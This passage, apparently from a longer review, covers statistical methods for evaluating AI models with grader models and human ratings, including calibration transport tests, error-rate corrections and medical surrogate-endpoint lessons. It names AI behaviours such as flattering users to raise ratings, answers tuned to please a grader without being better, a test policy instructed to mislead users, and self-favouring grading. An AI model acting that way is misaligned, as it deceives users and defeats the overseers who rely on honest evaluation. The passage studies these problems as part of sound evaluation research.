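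A grader that was better by the standard of Y\* would fail these checks. If it scored flattering answers at 0.5, its average score for the new version would be 0.58, the same as the idealised average. But users' ratings would average 0.18 higher than its scores. The company would conclude that the grader was too harsh and recalibrate it to reward flattery.

### Why scores and ratings can't settle the matter

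More data of the same kind wouldn't help the company discover its mistake. A second company's users could give the same ratings but stand by them after any amount of reflection. Both companies would collect the same scores and ratings with the same frequencies, however large their samples, so any statistical test would be equally likely to approve the new version at either company, although only the second company's users are better off with it. Statisticians say that the data don't identify Y\*, because different values of it fit the data equally well.

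*Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* (Gamba, Ha and colleagues, 2026) studies whether bias can be detected from disagreement among raters in Community Notes, the system on X where volunteers rate proposed fact-checking notes. The system's algorithm is designed to separate a note's quality from its raters' politics. In a simplified version of its model, a rating equals the note's quality plus the product of the rater's ideology and the note's political leaning, both of which are negative for the left and positive for the right.

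In their example, Note A leans left (−1) and has a quality of 0.8, while Note B leans right (+1) and has a quality of 0.6. The three reviewers have ideologies of −0.5, 0 and 2. But their ratings fit a second account just as well, in which every reviewer is one point further left, A's quality is −0.2 and B's is 1.6:

| | Ideology, first account | Ideology, second account | Rating of Note A | Rating of Note B |
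| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer 1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Reviewer 2 | 0 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Reviewer 3 | 2 | 1 | −1.2 | 2.6 |

For example, Reviewer 3's rating of Note B is 0.6 + 2 × 1 = 2.6 in the first account and 1.6 + 1 × 1 = 2.6 in the second. Note A is better in one account and Note B in the other, but the ratings fit both accounts equally well.

Gamba and colleagues prove that such a reversal exists for any two notes with different leanings, even if the model is exactly right and the ratings contain no noise. A method that uses only ratings therefore needs an anchor, meaning a point of view that counts as neutral. The standard algorithm sets its anchor by penalising large numbers, which moves the neutral point towards the average reviewer. If quality is unrelated to leaning, the algorithm recovers the true quality only when the average reviewer is neutral. The bridge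 assumption is also an anchor, since it treats the average rater as right about every answer.

Collecting several ratings of each answer helps with some errors, but not with errors that raters share. Nakamura (2025), in *Surrogate Representation Inference for Noisy Text and Image Annotations*, notes that most methods for correcting machine labels with human ones assume that the human labels contain no errors. When several people have labelled each text, Nakamura's method can estimate averages of the true label without this assumption, provided that people's errors don't depend on the text or on the true label. Users who overrate flattery violate this condition, because their errors depend on what the answer says. Nakamura also proposes a test of the condition, but it requires trusting some labels made by the researchers themselves.

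Larger panels don't always help either. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* points out that, when there is an objective truth, a single rater can rank two systems correctly while a panel of three ranks them in the wrong order.

### Stating a plausible range

The company can still work out how wrong its users would have to be for the new version to be a mistake. Suppose they overrate flattering answers by d more than they overrate candid ones. The new version's average rating is 0.05 higher, but it flatters 50 percentage points more often, so its true advantage is 0.05 − 0.5 × d. The advantage disappears at d = 0.10. The company doesn't need to know d exactly, only whether it is above or below 0.10:

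| Plausible range for d | New version's advantage in Y\* | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.05 | 0.025 to 0.05 | Release the new version |
| 0 to 0.30 | −0.10 to 0.05 | Unclear |
| 0.15 to 0.30 | −0.10 to −0.025 | Keep the old version |

This is a sensitivity analysis, in which researchers state how large an error might be, instead of assuming it is zero, and check whether the conclusion holds throughout that range. *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach* (Fan, Manzanares and colleagues, 2026) develops one for the method of Athey and colleagues, which assumes that the short-term outcomes capture the treatment's whole effect on the long-term outcome. Researchers get a single estimate if that assumption holds, but only worst-case limits if they assume nothing in its place. Between these extremes, they can specify how strongly the treatment and the long-term outcome might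 still be related among people with the same short-term outcomes. In data from a poverty programme in Pakistan, relaxing the assumption often reversed the sign of the estimated effect.

Worst-case limits are often too wide to be useful. If the company knows only that idealised judgements lie between 0 and 1, the new version's advantage could be anything from −0.5 to 0.5. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) notes that, in general, an informative sensitivity analysis usually has to limit how badly the assumptions can fail.

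Background knowledge can supply such a limit. In Fan and colleagues' class-size example, researchers might assume that smaller classes don't reduce later earnings among pupils with the same test scores, which excludes part of the range. The company might similarly assume that users don't underrate flattery relative to candour, which is why none of the ranges for d in the table go below zero.

Researchers can also replace the range with a probability for each possible error. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, model how the proxy label might differ from the true outcome. This makes predictions more accurate when researchers know a lot about how the label was produced. Otherwise, they can still use the model to see how much the predictions depend on their guesses. Tests of whether an algorithm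 treats groups fairly can also give misleading results when the labels are biased proxies, and *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) applies sensitivity analysis to these tests.

Whichever form the analysis takes, the company needs evidence other than S and Y to set its range, such as ratings from better-informed judges or records of what later happened to users. It also has to be careful about reusing a range. Even if users barely overrate flattery about business plans, the same may not be true of medical advice.

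## Does a grader calibrated on one system stay accurate on another?

The company behind the health assistant would also like to reuse its calibration, so that it can pay for clinicians' time once and score every later version of the assistant cheaply. This works only if a given score, such as 0.9, predicts the same clinician rating when a different system wrote the answer.

### How the transport test works

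Landesberg and Narayan check this with a small sample of labels from each new system. For the health assistant, the steps would be:

1. Clinicians rate a random sample of the old version's answers, and the company fits f to these ratings and the grader's scores.
2. The new version answers the prompts, the grader scores its answers, and the company converts the scores with f. The average, say 0.80, is a provisional estimate of the new version's level.
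3. Clinicians rate a random sample of the new version's answers.
4. The company subtracts the prediction from each of these ratings. An answer with a rating of 0.70 and a prediction of 0.85 has a residual of −0.15.
5. The company tests whether the average residual differs from zero.

The last step is an ordinary t-test, which divides the average residual by its standard error. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.25 and there are 100 of them, the standard error is 0.25/√100 = 0.025. An average residual more than about two standard errors from zero counts as a failure, so −0.03 would pass and −0.06 would fail.

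If the new version passes, the company reuses f. If it fails, the company can fit a new f with labels from the new version, or refuse to report a level based on the grader and rely on the clinicians' ratings alone. It could also add the average residual to its estimate, which would turn 0.80 into 0.74. Landesberg and Narayan prefer fitting a new f where possible, because moving every score by the same amount only corrects the average.

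The labelled sample has to be random. If clinicians rated only the answers that users complained about, the average residual would probably be negative even with a perfect f. The test should also allow for error in f, which the company learned from a limited number of labels. Landesberg and Narayan refit f several times, leaving out a different part of the labels each time, and add the variation between the results to the uncertainty.

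### Why f can fail on the same prompts

Calibration can fail even if users keep asking the same questions. Suppose the old version writes plain paragraphs and the new one adds headings and a summary, which raise the grader's scores but not the clinicians' ratings. Answers that would have scored 0.6 now score 0.9. The company still converts 0.9 to a predicted rating of 0.7, although clinicians would give these answers 0.55. Calibration can also hold when the questions change. If users start asking about headaches instead of calves, f remains accurate as long as answers that score 0.9 still get 0.7 from clinicians on average.

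f can also fail when the grader has no bias towards any style, because f depends on how good the old version's answers were. Suppose clinicians label answers only as good or bad, and half of the old version's answers are good. The grader approves 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. Out of 100 old answers it approves 45 good ones and 15 bad ones, so f is 45/60 = 0.75 for an approved answer and 5/40 = 0.125 for a rejected one.

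Suppose 80% of the new version's answers are good and the grader makes mistakes at the same rates as before. Out of 100 answers, it approves 72 good ones and 6 bad ones. The average calibrated score is 0.78 × 0.75 + 0.22 × 0.125 = 0.61, but the true share of good answers is 0.80. An approved answer from the new version is good 92% of the time, but f still predicts 75%. Calibration has pulled the estimate towards the old version's level, and the raw approval rate of 0.78 is much closer here. In the same way, f overrates systems that are worse than the old one.

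### The Chatbot Arena experiment

Landesberg and Narayan tried their method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from anonymous models. Five policies answered every prompt. The base policy was Llama 3.3 70B with ordinary instructions, and a "clone" differed from it only in its random seed. A third used the larger Llama 3.1 405B. The fourth was instructed to imagine parallel universes and pick the response that would most improve the user's life, and the fifth to confuse and mislead the user.

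GPT-4.1-nano was the grader and GPT-5 was the oracle. GPT-5 labelled every answer, so Landesberg and Narayan could hide most of the labels, estimate each policy's average from the rest, and compare the estimate with the average from the full set. They repeated this 50 times for each combination of sample size and share of labels kept.

The 99% ranking accuracy mentioned earlier came from the largest sample. Average accuracy was 91% with raw scores and 94% with calibration, and most of that gain came from accounting for answer length. Some comparisons were also easy, since four of the ten pairs formed by the five policies included the policy designed to perform badly.

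The fourteenfold saving is relative to labelling every answer. For the same $4.05, one could skip the grader and buy about 370 GPT-5 labels for each policy, which might also rank most of the policies correctly.

Calibration made a bigger difference to levels. It reduced the typical error from 0.083 to 0.023, and valid confidence intervals also required it. A 95% interval should contain the true value in about 95% of repetitions, a share called its coverage. Intervals based on the raw scores had a coverage of 0%. With 5,000 scores and a standard deviation of 0.25, the interval extends only 0.007 to either side of the average, so it misses the true value if the average is off by 0.08.

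When Landesberg and Narayan treated f as exact, intervals based on calibrated scores still covered the true value only 15% to 52% of the time. Coverage rose to about 95% when they added the average residual from the labelled sample to the estimate, and refitted f on many resamples of the data so that the intervals reflected the error in f. These figures exclude the unhelpful policy.

The clone, the larger model and the parallel-universes policy all passed the transport test. The unhelpful policy failed it, with an average residual of −0.31 (p < 0.001). Landesberg and Narayan say this did not affect its rank because its corrected average of about 0.48 was well below the others' 0.75 or so. But if 0.48 is the corrected figure, the uncorrected one was 0.79, which would have ranked the worst policy first. The high ranking accuracy suggests that 0.48 is the uncorrected figure.

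The test detected a gross failure, and f stayed accurate after an ordinary change of model or instructions. The experiment did not include any case in between, such as a policy that had learned to score well with the grader without trying to mislead the user.

It also tested only the link from S to Y. GPT-5 and the grader had identical instructions to rate relevance, helpfulness, clarity and completeness, with no mention of accuracy. If both models scored a confident but false answer 0.9, its residual would be zero. Human ratings might also be harder for a small model to predict than GPT-5's were.

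### A model that graded its own code

In a second experiment, Landesberg and Narayan used programming problems, where Y was whether the code passed its tests. GPT-4o-mini estimated each program's chance of passing, and they fitted f on programs by GPT-4o. This calibration passed the transport test for two other versions of GPT-4o with different instructions. It failed for programs written by GPT-4o-mini, with an average residual of −0.065 (p = 0.006). Landesberg and Narayan attribute the failure to GPT-4o-mini favouring its own work, and warn against letting models grade themselves without an audit.

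The warning is sensible, but the result has another explanation. GPT-4o's programs passed 87.4% of the time and GPT-4o-mini's passed 80.9%, a difference of exactly 0.065. A grader that couldn't distinguish working code from broken code would produce the same residual, because f would return GPT-4o's average for every program. This grader was close to that, approving working code only about five percentage points more often than broken code. For a policy that wrote buggy code on purpose and passed 56.0% of the time, the average residual was −0.28, close to the whole 0.31 drop in pass rate from GPT-4o's.

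The two successes are weak evidence for the same reason. Those versions passed 87.2% and 87.4% of the time, so f would have transported to them even if it had ignored the scores. Testing whether self-preference played a part would require another model of similar ability to grade the same programs.

### What a pass can miss

A test with few labels will miss moderate biases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a bias at the usual 5% significance level, the bias has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the 80%). With a residual standard deviation of 0.25 and 100 labels, that is 2.8 × 0.025 = 0.07. The new version in the earlier example had a transport error of −0.04, which the test would often miss:

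| Labels | Bias detected 80% of the time | Chance of detecting a bias of 0.04 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.10 | 20% |
| 100 | 0.07 | 36% |
| 200 | 0.05 | 62% |
| 400 | 0.035 | 89% |
| 1,225 | 0.02 | over 99% |

Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per policy. That is enough to catch a policy like their unhelpful one, but not to separate two good versions that differ by a few hundredths. Testing several systems at once makes small biases harder to detect. In the Arena experiment, they used a significance level of 1.25% for each of the four policies to keep false alarms rare overall. At that level, the smallest bias detectable 80% of the time with 100 labels rises from 0.07 to 0.083.

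If the company treats a pass as proof that f works, it has a reason to collect as few labels as possible. An equivalence test removes this incentive by asking whether the bias is small enough to ignore. The company first chooses the largest bias it could tolerate, say 0.05 in either direction. It then reuses f only if the 90% confidence interval for the average residual lies entirely between −0.05 and 0.05. Here are two invented audits, again with a residual standard deviation of 0.25:

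| Labels | Average residual | 90% interval | Usual test | Equivalence test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | −0.030 | −0.071 to 0.011 | Pass | Fail |
| 2,500 | −0.012 | −0.020 to −0.004 | Fail | Pass |

The usual test gives the wrong result in both cases for the company's purposes. It accepts f when the bias could be as large as 0.07 and rejects f when the bias is almost certainly harmless.

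The equivalence test needs more labels. Even if f has no bias, the company needs about 214 labels for an 80% chance of passing with a tolerance of 0.05, and about 1,340 with a tolerance of 0.02. At the earlier figures of 127 seconds per judgement and $100 an hour, the labels would cost about $750 and $4,700 respectively.

Transport errors can cancel out, as bridge errors can, and neither test detects them when they do. If f overrates answers about medicines by 0.10 and underrates answers about exercise by 0.10, the average residual is zero when each topic makes up half of the prompts, but −0.06 when medicines make up 80%.

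Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the residuals separately in ten bands of score, and for particular groups of users where fairness matters. But 100 labels spread over ten bands leave ten in each, too few to reliably detect a bias smaller than about 0.22. It's probably better to pick two or three subgroups where a mistake would matter most and collect enough labels for those. Landesberg and Narayan also advise against reporting a level when more than 5% of the new answers score outside the range of the calibration sample and f is flat at its ends, because the company then can't tell from its labels what such scores mean.

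### Correcting for the grader's error rates

When labels are simply good or bad, the company can correct for the grader's mistakes in another way. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for working out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It needs the grader's sensitivity, the share of good answers that it approves, and its specificity, the share of bad answers that it rejects:

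share of good answers = (approval rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example where f gave 0.61, the approval rate was 0.78, the sensitivity 0.90 and the specificity 0.70. The formula gives 0.48/0.60 = 0.80, which is correct. The formula works because sensitivity is an average over good answers only and specificity is an average over bad answers only, so neither has to change when the mix of good and bad answers changes.

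Landesberg and Narayan confirmed this advantage on 9,999 pairs of Chatbot Arena answers, in which the first answer won about half the time. When they built calibration samples in which it won 30% or 70% of the time, their own method was off by 0.14 in one direction or the other, while the average bias of the Rogan-Gladen estimate stayed below 0.007. In their main comparison, which had no such mismatch, their method gave intervals about nine times narrower than Rogan-Gladen did, partly because the Rogan-Gladen formula loses information by reducing every score to a yes or a no.

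This limits where the correction can be used. Lee and colleagues describe an extension to more than two categories, but a continuous rating, such as a clinician's 0.7, still has to be put into a category first. With the error rates above and an approval rate of 0.3, Lee and colleagues also need about 200 labels, split evenly between good and bad answers, to get a 95% interval less than 0.1 wide.

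The formula has its own transport assumption, that the grader's error rates are the same for the new system. If they aren't, the division enlarges the resulting error. Suppose half of the new version's answers are good, but its polished style leads the grader to approve 50% of the bad ones instead of 30%. The approval rate is then 0.70 instead of 0.60, and the corrected estimate is 0.40/0.60 = 0.67 instead of 0.50. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that approves good and bad answers at the same rate. With a J of 0.1, an error of 0.05 in the approval rate becomes an error of 0.5 in the estimate.

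*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example of this problem, comparing Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 percentage points better, but the raw verdicts of one grader, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates increased that apparent deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The grader's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so checking J for each model would have clearly revealed the problem.

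In mathematics there was no such warning, because the difference in J between the models was compatible with zero for both graders that Fiedler tried. The models were practically tied, yet the shared correction put Gemma behind by 8.9 points with one grader and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded a tie. Using separate error rates for each model avoids this false confidence, but it can make the interval too wide to be informative. In the biology comparison with Mistral Large, the interval ran from 64 points worse to 53 points better.

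The method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also builds the error rates into the estimate and can let them vary between groups of answers. This should help when the company knows which kinds of answer the grader grades badly.

### Labelling some answers from every system

A company that doesn't want to assume transport can collect labels from every system it evaluates. Prediction-powered inference takes the average score across all of a system's answers and adds the average of label minus score in a random labelled sample of them. If the raw scores average 0.87 and clinicians' ratings in the sample average 0.11 below the scores, the estimate is 0.76. This is the quick fix from the transport test, applied to every system instead of only after a failed test.

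A refined version called PPI++ gives the scores a weight that shrinks towards zero when scores and labels are weakly correlated, so a useless grader does little harm. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ was the only method to put Gemma ahead, although it overestimated the lead at 13 to 15 points.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare the two families of corrections in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They prove that in large samples, even basic prediction-powered inference has lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimate unless the grader is perfect. They also derive the most precise estimator in a broad class. It replaces each score with the average label of answers that have that score, then adds the average residual, much as Landesberg and Narayan do to get valid confidence intervals. When labels and verdicts are yes-or-no, PPI++ with the best weight is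 just as precise in large samples, but with finer scores, a flexible curve relating scores to labels can be more precise.

These results assume that the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers the company wants to evaluate. Chen and colleagues leave systematic differences between the two to future work, so their ranking of the methods doesn't apply when the company reuses old labels. The Rogan-Gladen formula has the advantage in that case, provided the grader's error rates haven't changed.

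They also tested the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena, comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. Each comparison had 414 to 494 votes, and they used a random 10% of these for calibration. The 90% intervals from raw verdicts covered the true win rate nearly always for some combinations of grader and opponent, and never for others. The Rogan-Gladen intervals always covered it, but they were 0.76 to 0.96 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, so they ruled out little. PPI++ and the other efficient methods gave intervals 0.27 to 0.30 wide with about the right coverage.

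The graders seem to have added nothing to this result, since by the textbook formula 41 to 49 votes alone give a 90% interval about 0.23 to 0.26 wide. The graders' scores were only weakly related to what users preferred, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46, and no correction can recover information that the scores don't contain.

### How many labels a grader can save

The saving depends on how closely the scores follow the labels. If the company can have as many scores as it likes, Chen and colleagues' variance formula implies that PPI++ with the best weight saves a share of the labels equal to the squared correlation between scores and labels. A correlation of 0.5 saves a quarter of the labels, and one of 0.9 saves 81%. Halving the number of labels requires a correlation of about 0.71.

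Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that when a grader is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, no debiasing method can reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed by more than half.

A simple case shows where the limit comes from. Suppose the system answers yes-or-no questions, and the grader answers them too and approves the system's answer if the two match. Both are right 90% of the time. In the best case, the grader is right on every question the system gets wrong, so it catches all of the system's mistakes, which are 10% of the answers. But the grader's own mistakes then all fall on questions the system got right, so it wrongly rejects another 10% of the answers, and half of its rejections are false. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth is 0.44, so it saves 44% of the labels. If both were right 99%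 of the time, the best case would be a saving of 49.5%.

Real graders rarely make mistakes in such a convenient pattern. If the grader and the system were each right 80% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the saving would be only 26%. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, the savings were smaller than the theoretical limit.

The theorem doesn't apply when the grader is more accurate than the system, for instance when a leading model checks the work of a much smaller one. It matters most for newly released models, which may be better than any available grader.

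Lee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by asking when using human labels to correct a grader with the Rogan-Gladen formula is better than averaging the labels alone. If the grader is equally accurate on good and bad answers, it has to be right at least 85% of the time to be worth using, even in the most favourable case, where half of the answers are good. None of the seven graders they tried on Chatbot Arena met their condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark for graders.

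Reusing one calibration for many systems can save far more than half of the labels, but only because the company assumes that f transports, and checking this assumption also takes labels. The equivalence test with a tolerance of 0.05, for example, needs 214. If the clinicians' ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, those labels alone would give the new version's average rating to within about 0.04. Combining them with the grader's scores, as in prediction-powered inference, would reduce this margin to about 0.03 if the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.25.

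## Can experiments test whether ratings track the ideal?

The transport test takes the clinicians' ratings as given, so it can't show whether they are good. To find out, the company needs an experiment that compares the ratings with something closer to what it really wants.

Medical researchers have faced this problem for decades. It can take ten years to find out whether a cancer drug prolongs life, so they often look first at a surrogate, a quicker or cheaper measure used to predict the outcome they care about. For example, they use blood pressure to predict heart attacks and tumour size to predict survival. Researchers have a big advantage over the company because they eventually observe the outcome and can see which surrogates were misleading.

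### A surrogate that failed

Heart attack survivors with many irregular heartbeats have a higher risk of sudden death. Several drugs suppress these beats, so doctors hoped the drugs would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this in the late 1980s. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), doctors first tried three drugs on 2,309 patients and suppressed the irregular beats, the surrogate measure, in 1,727 of them. They then randomly assigned only these patients, for whom the drugs had already worked by that measure, to an active drug or a placebo.

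After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). The investigators stopped the part of the trial that used these two drugs. The final report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), recorded 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

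Other measurements would have given little warning of the extra deaths, because non-fatal heart failure, fainting and repeat heart attacks were about as common in both groups. The deaths remained unexplained in the final report.

### When is a surrogate valid?

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict standard under which a measure counts as a surrogate only if a test of whether treatments affect it differently is also a valid test of whether they affect the true outcome differently. In practice, Prentice checks that the surrogate predicts the outcome and that, once the surrogate is known, the treatment gives no further information about the outcome. Molenberghs (2002) points out that these two conditions match the definition exactly only for yes-or-no outcomes. If both conditions had held in CAST, suppressing irregular heartbeats would have lowered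 the death rate.

A surrogate that is valid for one treatment may be useless for another. In Prentice's example, blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease when researchers compare drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when they compare drugs that lower cholesterol.

For ratings, Prentice's second condition would mean that answers with the same rating have the same average idealised judgement, whichever policy wrote them. The bridge assumption can hold even when this condition fails. Suppose the idealised judgement is 0.5 for every answer from the old policy and 0.7 for every answer from the new one, and each rating is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. The ratings are right on average for each policy, so the bridge assumption holds. But among answers rated 0.6, the idealised judgement is 0.5 for the old policy's and 0.7 for the new policy's, so Prentice's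 condition fails. An experiment on the bridge assumption should therefore compare averages for each policy instead of matching answers by rating.

A treatment can even improve a surrogate that goes with better outcomes and still make the outcome worse, which is the surrogate paradox. VanderWeele (2013) traced it to three possible causes, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists as questions to ask about any proposed surrogate. The examples here are invented:

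| Possible cause | In medicine | With ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The treatment also affects the outcome by another route | A drug shrinks tumours but damages the heart | A new version writes more clearly but makes more dosage errors, which raters don't check |
| Something else makes the surrogate and the outcome go together | Healthier patients respond better to a drug and would live longer anyway | Better models write answers that are both tidier and more accurate, but training for tidiness alone costs some accuracy |
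| The treatment changes the surrogate in cases where it doesn't matter | A drug lowers harmlessly raised blood pressure but raises it in people at risk | Ratings rise for small talk but fall for medical answers |

The last cause is the least obvious. Suppose 80% of prompts are small talk, where ratings rise by 0.05 but idealised judgements stay the same, and 20% are medical questions, where both fall by 0.10. The average rating rises by 0.8 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02, while the average idealised judgement falls by 0.02.

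### Looking across many trials

Fleming and DeMets (1996) reviewed surrogates that had misled researchers and warned that "a correlate does not a surrogate make". *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) explains how researchers now check whether a surrogate is valid. They test whether individual patients who do well on the surrogate also do well on the outcome, and whether, across trials, treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on the outcome. The second test requires many randomised trials, and researchers usually summarise the result with R², the share of the variation in effects on the outcome that effects on the surrogate can explain.

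In 12 trials with 11,955 breast cancer patients, those with no detectable cancer left after drug treatment before surgery had less than half the other patients' rate of later relapse, progression or death. But the trial-level R² was only 0.03, so a drug that cleared more tumours didn't predictably prevent more of these events. In another group of breast cancer trials, disease-free survival predicted overall survival well, both for individual patients and across trials, with an R² of 0.85.

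Buyse and colleagues give several reasons why the two levels can disagree, including side effects, differences between patients, and doctors responding to the surrogate itself. If doctors give stronger drugs to patients whose tumours remain, those patients may catch up with those whose tumours disappeared. A company could create the same problem by having staff rewrite every answer that raters score poorly before users see it.

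Even a good trial-level result can go out of date. In ten older trials in advanced colorectal cancer, a treatment's effect on the time until the disease worsened predicted its effect on survival almost perfectly (R² = 0.98). A later analysis of 22 trials found an R² of 0.46. Buyse and colleagues say new treatments given after the disease had worsened may have weakened the link. New kinds of drug can weaken it too. For checkpoint inhibitors, which help the immune system attack cancer, *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes* reports a correlation of 0.42 between effects on the same surrogate and effects on survival.

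*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies the trial-level approach to AI products, treating each change to a product, such as a new prompt or model, as a trial. A company that wants to release changes without testing them on users needs to know whether changes in its scores have predicted changes in what users do. Agreement between graders and people on single answers doesn't show this. Schultzberg proves that Prentice's condition can hold in every experiment even though effects on the score don't predict effects on users, and that effects on the score can predict effects on users even though the condition fails.

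Estimates of the relationship between score effects and user effects can be too low or too high. If 80% of the observed variation in score effects and 50% of that in user effects is real, and the rest is noise, a true R² of 0.6 will appear as 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. Combining different kinds of change can also produce a relationship that doesn't exist within each kind. In one of Schultzberg's examples, two classes of change each have an R² of zero, but the combined data have an R² of 0.81. This could happen if model swaps tend to improve both scores and outcomes, while small wording changes improve neither.

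Schultzberg tried the approach on 183 headline tests from Upworthy, a website that randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same article. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. After correction for noise, the R² between effects on these ratings and effects on clicks was 0.023. Releasing a headline without a test would have required an improvement of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so under the rule every headline had to be tested with real readers. This result makes sense when the grader rates clarity and the outcome is clicks, but a company could easily choose a similarly mismatched grader without noticing.

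### Surrogacy, comparability and transport

In the job training example, the surrogate index of Athey and colleagues, their prediction of a long-term outcome from several short-term ones, reduced the standard error of the estimated long-term effect by 35%. Besides random assignment, it relies on two conditions:

- **Surrogacy:** among people with the same short-term outcomes and background, the treatment makes no further difference to the long-term outcome.
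- **Comparability:** short-term outcomes predict the long-term outcome in the same way in the historical data and in the new experiment.

*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) describes surrogacy and comparability as claims that a relationship stays the same, the first across treatment groups and the second across experiments. Surrogacy can fail even when the treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the short-term outcomes. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) notes that it also requires that no unmeasured factor affects both the short-term and the long-term outcomes. For example, motivated people may find jobs quickly and also keep them. A programme that gets less motivated people into jobs just as quickly may do less for their careers than the surrogate index predicts.

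Comparability is a special case of the question of when a finding from one setting applies in another. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2015) defines transportability as a licence to transfer causal effects from an experiment to a new population that researchers can observe but not experiment on. The method starts with a diagram of what causes what, marked to show where the two populations may differ. Researchers can use it to work out, before they see any data, whether the transfer is possible and which measurements it needs.

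A company could use the same reasoning for bridge error. If only the mix of topics changes, it can reweight the average error it estimated for each topic. If the assistant has also learned a new writing style, reweighting by topic isn't enough, because the error within each topic may have changed.

### Language models in place of readers

In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) ask when a language model can replace the people in an A/B test, an experiment that randomly shows each user one of two versions. They treat the model's output as a surrogate for the human response and use a human sample to learn how to convert the output into that response. The conversion gives the correct average effect if surrogacy and comparability hold.

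They also used the Upworthy data, and picked the 417 tests in which one headline was a question and the other wasn't. Questions lowered the share of readers who clicked by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini predicted the click rate of each headline ten times, and the researchers averaged its predictions:

| Method | Estimated effect (percentage points) | Share of the human effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
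| Human readers | −0.116 | 100% |
| Raw model predictions | −0.045 | 39% |
| Linear calibration | −0.056 | 48% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% |
| Random forest | −0.079 | 68% |

The last two methods can learn curved relationships. Persson and colleagues say these methods close the gap to the human effect, meaning that the remaining difference is within sampling error. That description is generous, since the estimates are still about a third too small, but it could be correct.

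Their falsification test for surrogacy works like the transport test, but checks the average residual separately in each treatment group, using human data held out from fitting the conversion. If headlines phrased as questions put readers off in a way that the model's predictions don't reflect, the conversion will predict too many clicks for those headlines and too few for others. If the conversion is flexible enough, an average residual clearly different from zero refutes surrogacy.

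On the most recent fifth of the tests, linear calibration failed by 3.8 standard errors, while the other two methods passed. But Persson and colleagues averaged the errors in this check over both kinds of headline. An error in favour of questions would therefore cancel out an equal error against the other headlines, even though the comparison between the two kinds would be wrong.

They also derive a limit on the error when the new data overlap little with the old, based on the total variation distance between the two distributions. This distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If outcomes lie between −B and B, the new data can shift the estimated effect by at most 2B times the sum of the distances for the two treatment groups. For the early and late Upworthy tests, the actual error was about 0.0001, but the distances were about 0.83 and 0.82, which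 gives a limit of 3.30. That limit rules out nothing, because two effects on a click rate can never differ by more than 2.

No test on old treatments can show that surrogacy will hold for a new one, because the new treatment may affect people through a different mechanism. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests*, a summary for practitioners, calls Upworthy a near-ideal case because headlines are short texts and the tests are all similar. The method is hardest to justify for unfamiliar changes, where companies would most like to use it.

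Persson and colleagues note that a company interested in long-term outcomes needs two surrogates in a row. The model's output stands in for short-term behaviour, which in turn stands in for the long-term outcome. The health company also relies on two surrogates, with S standing in for Y and Y for Y\*.

### An experiment with richer labels

For most answers, the company will never get anything as clear as a count of deaths. The closest substitute is a richer label, R, from judges who have more time, expertise or information than usual. A policy's average bridge error then splits into two parts:

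E[Y\* − Y] = E[R − Y] + E[Y\* − R]

The company can measure the first part but not the second. Here is one way to do it:

1. Choose several deliberately different policies, including some that might exploit weaknesses in the ordinary ratings, such as one that reassures everybody.
2. Draw a random sample of prompts and have every policy answer them.
3. Collect an ordinary label and a richer label on each answer, from different people who don't know which policy wrote it or what the other person thought.
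4. Average R − Y for each policy, and test whether this gap is zero and whether it differs between policies.
5. Check whether suspected features, such as length, confidence or flattery, explain the gap.
6. Train a policy to get higher ordinary ratings, and repeat the measurement on its answers.

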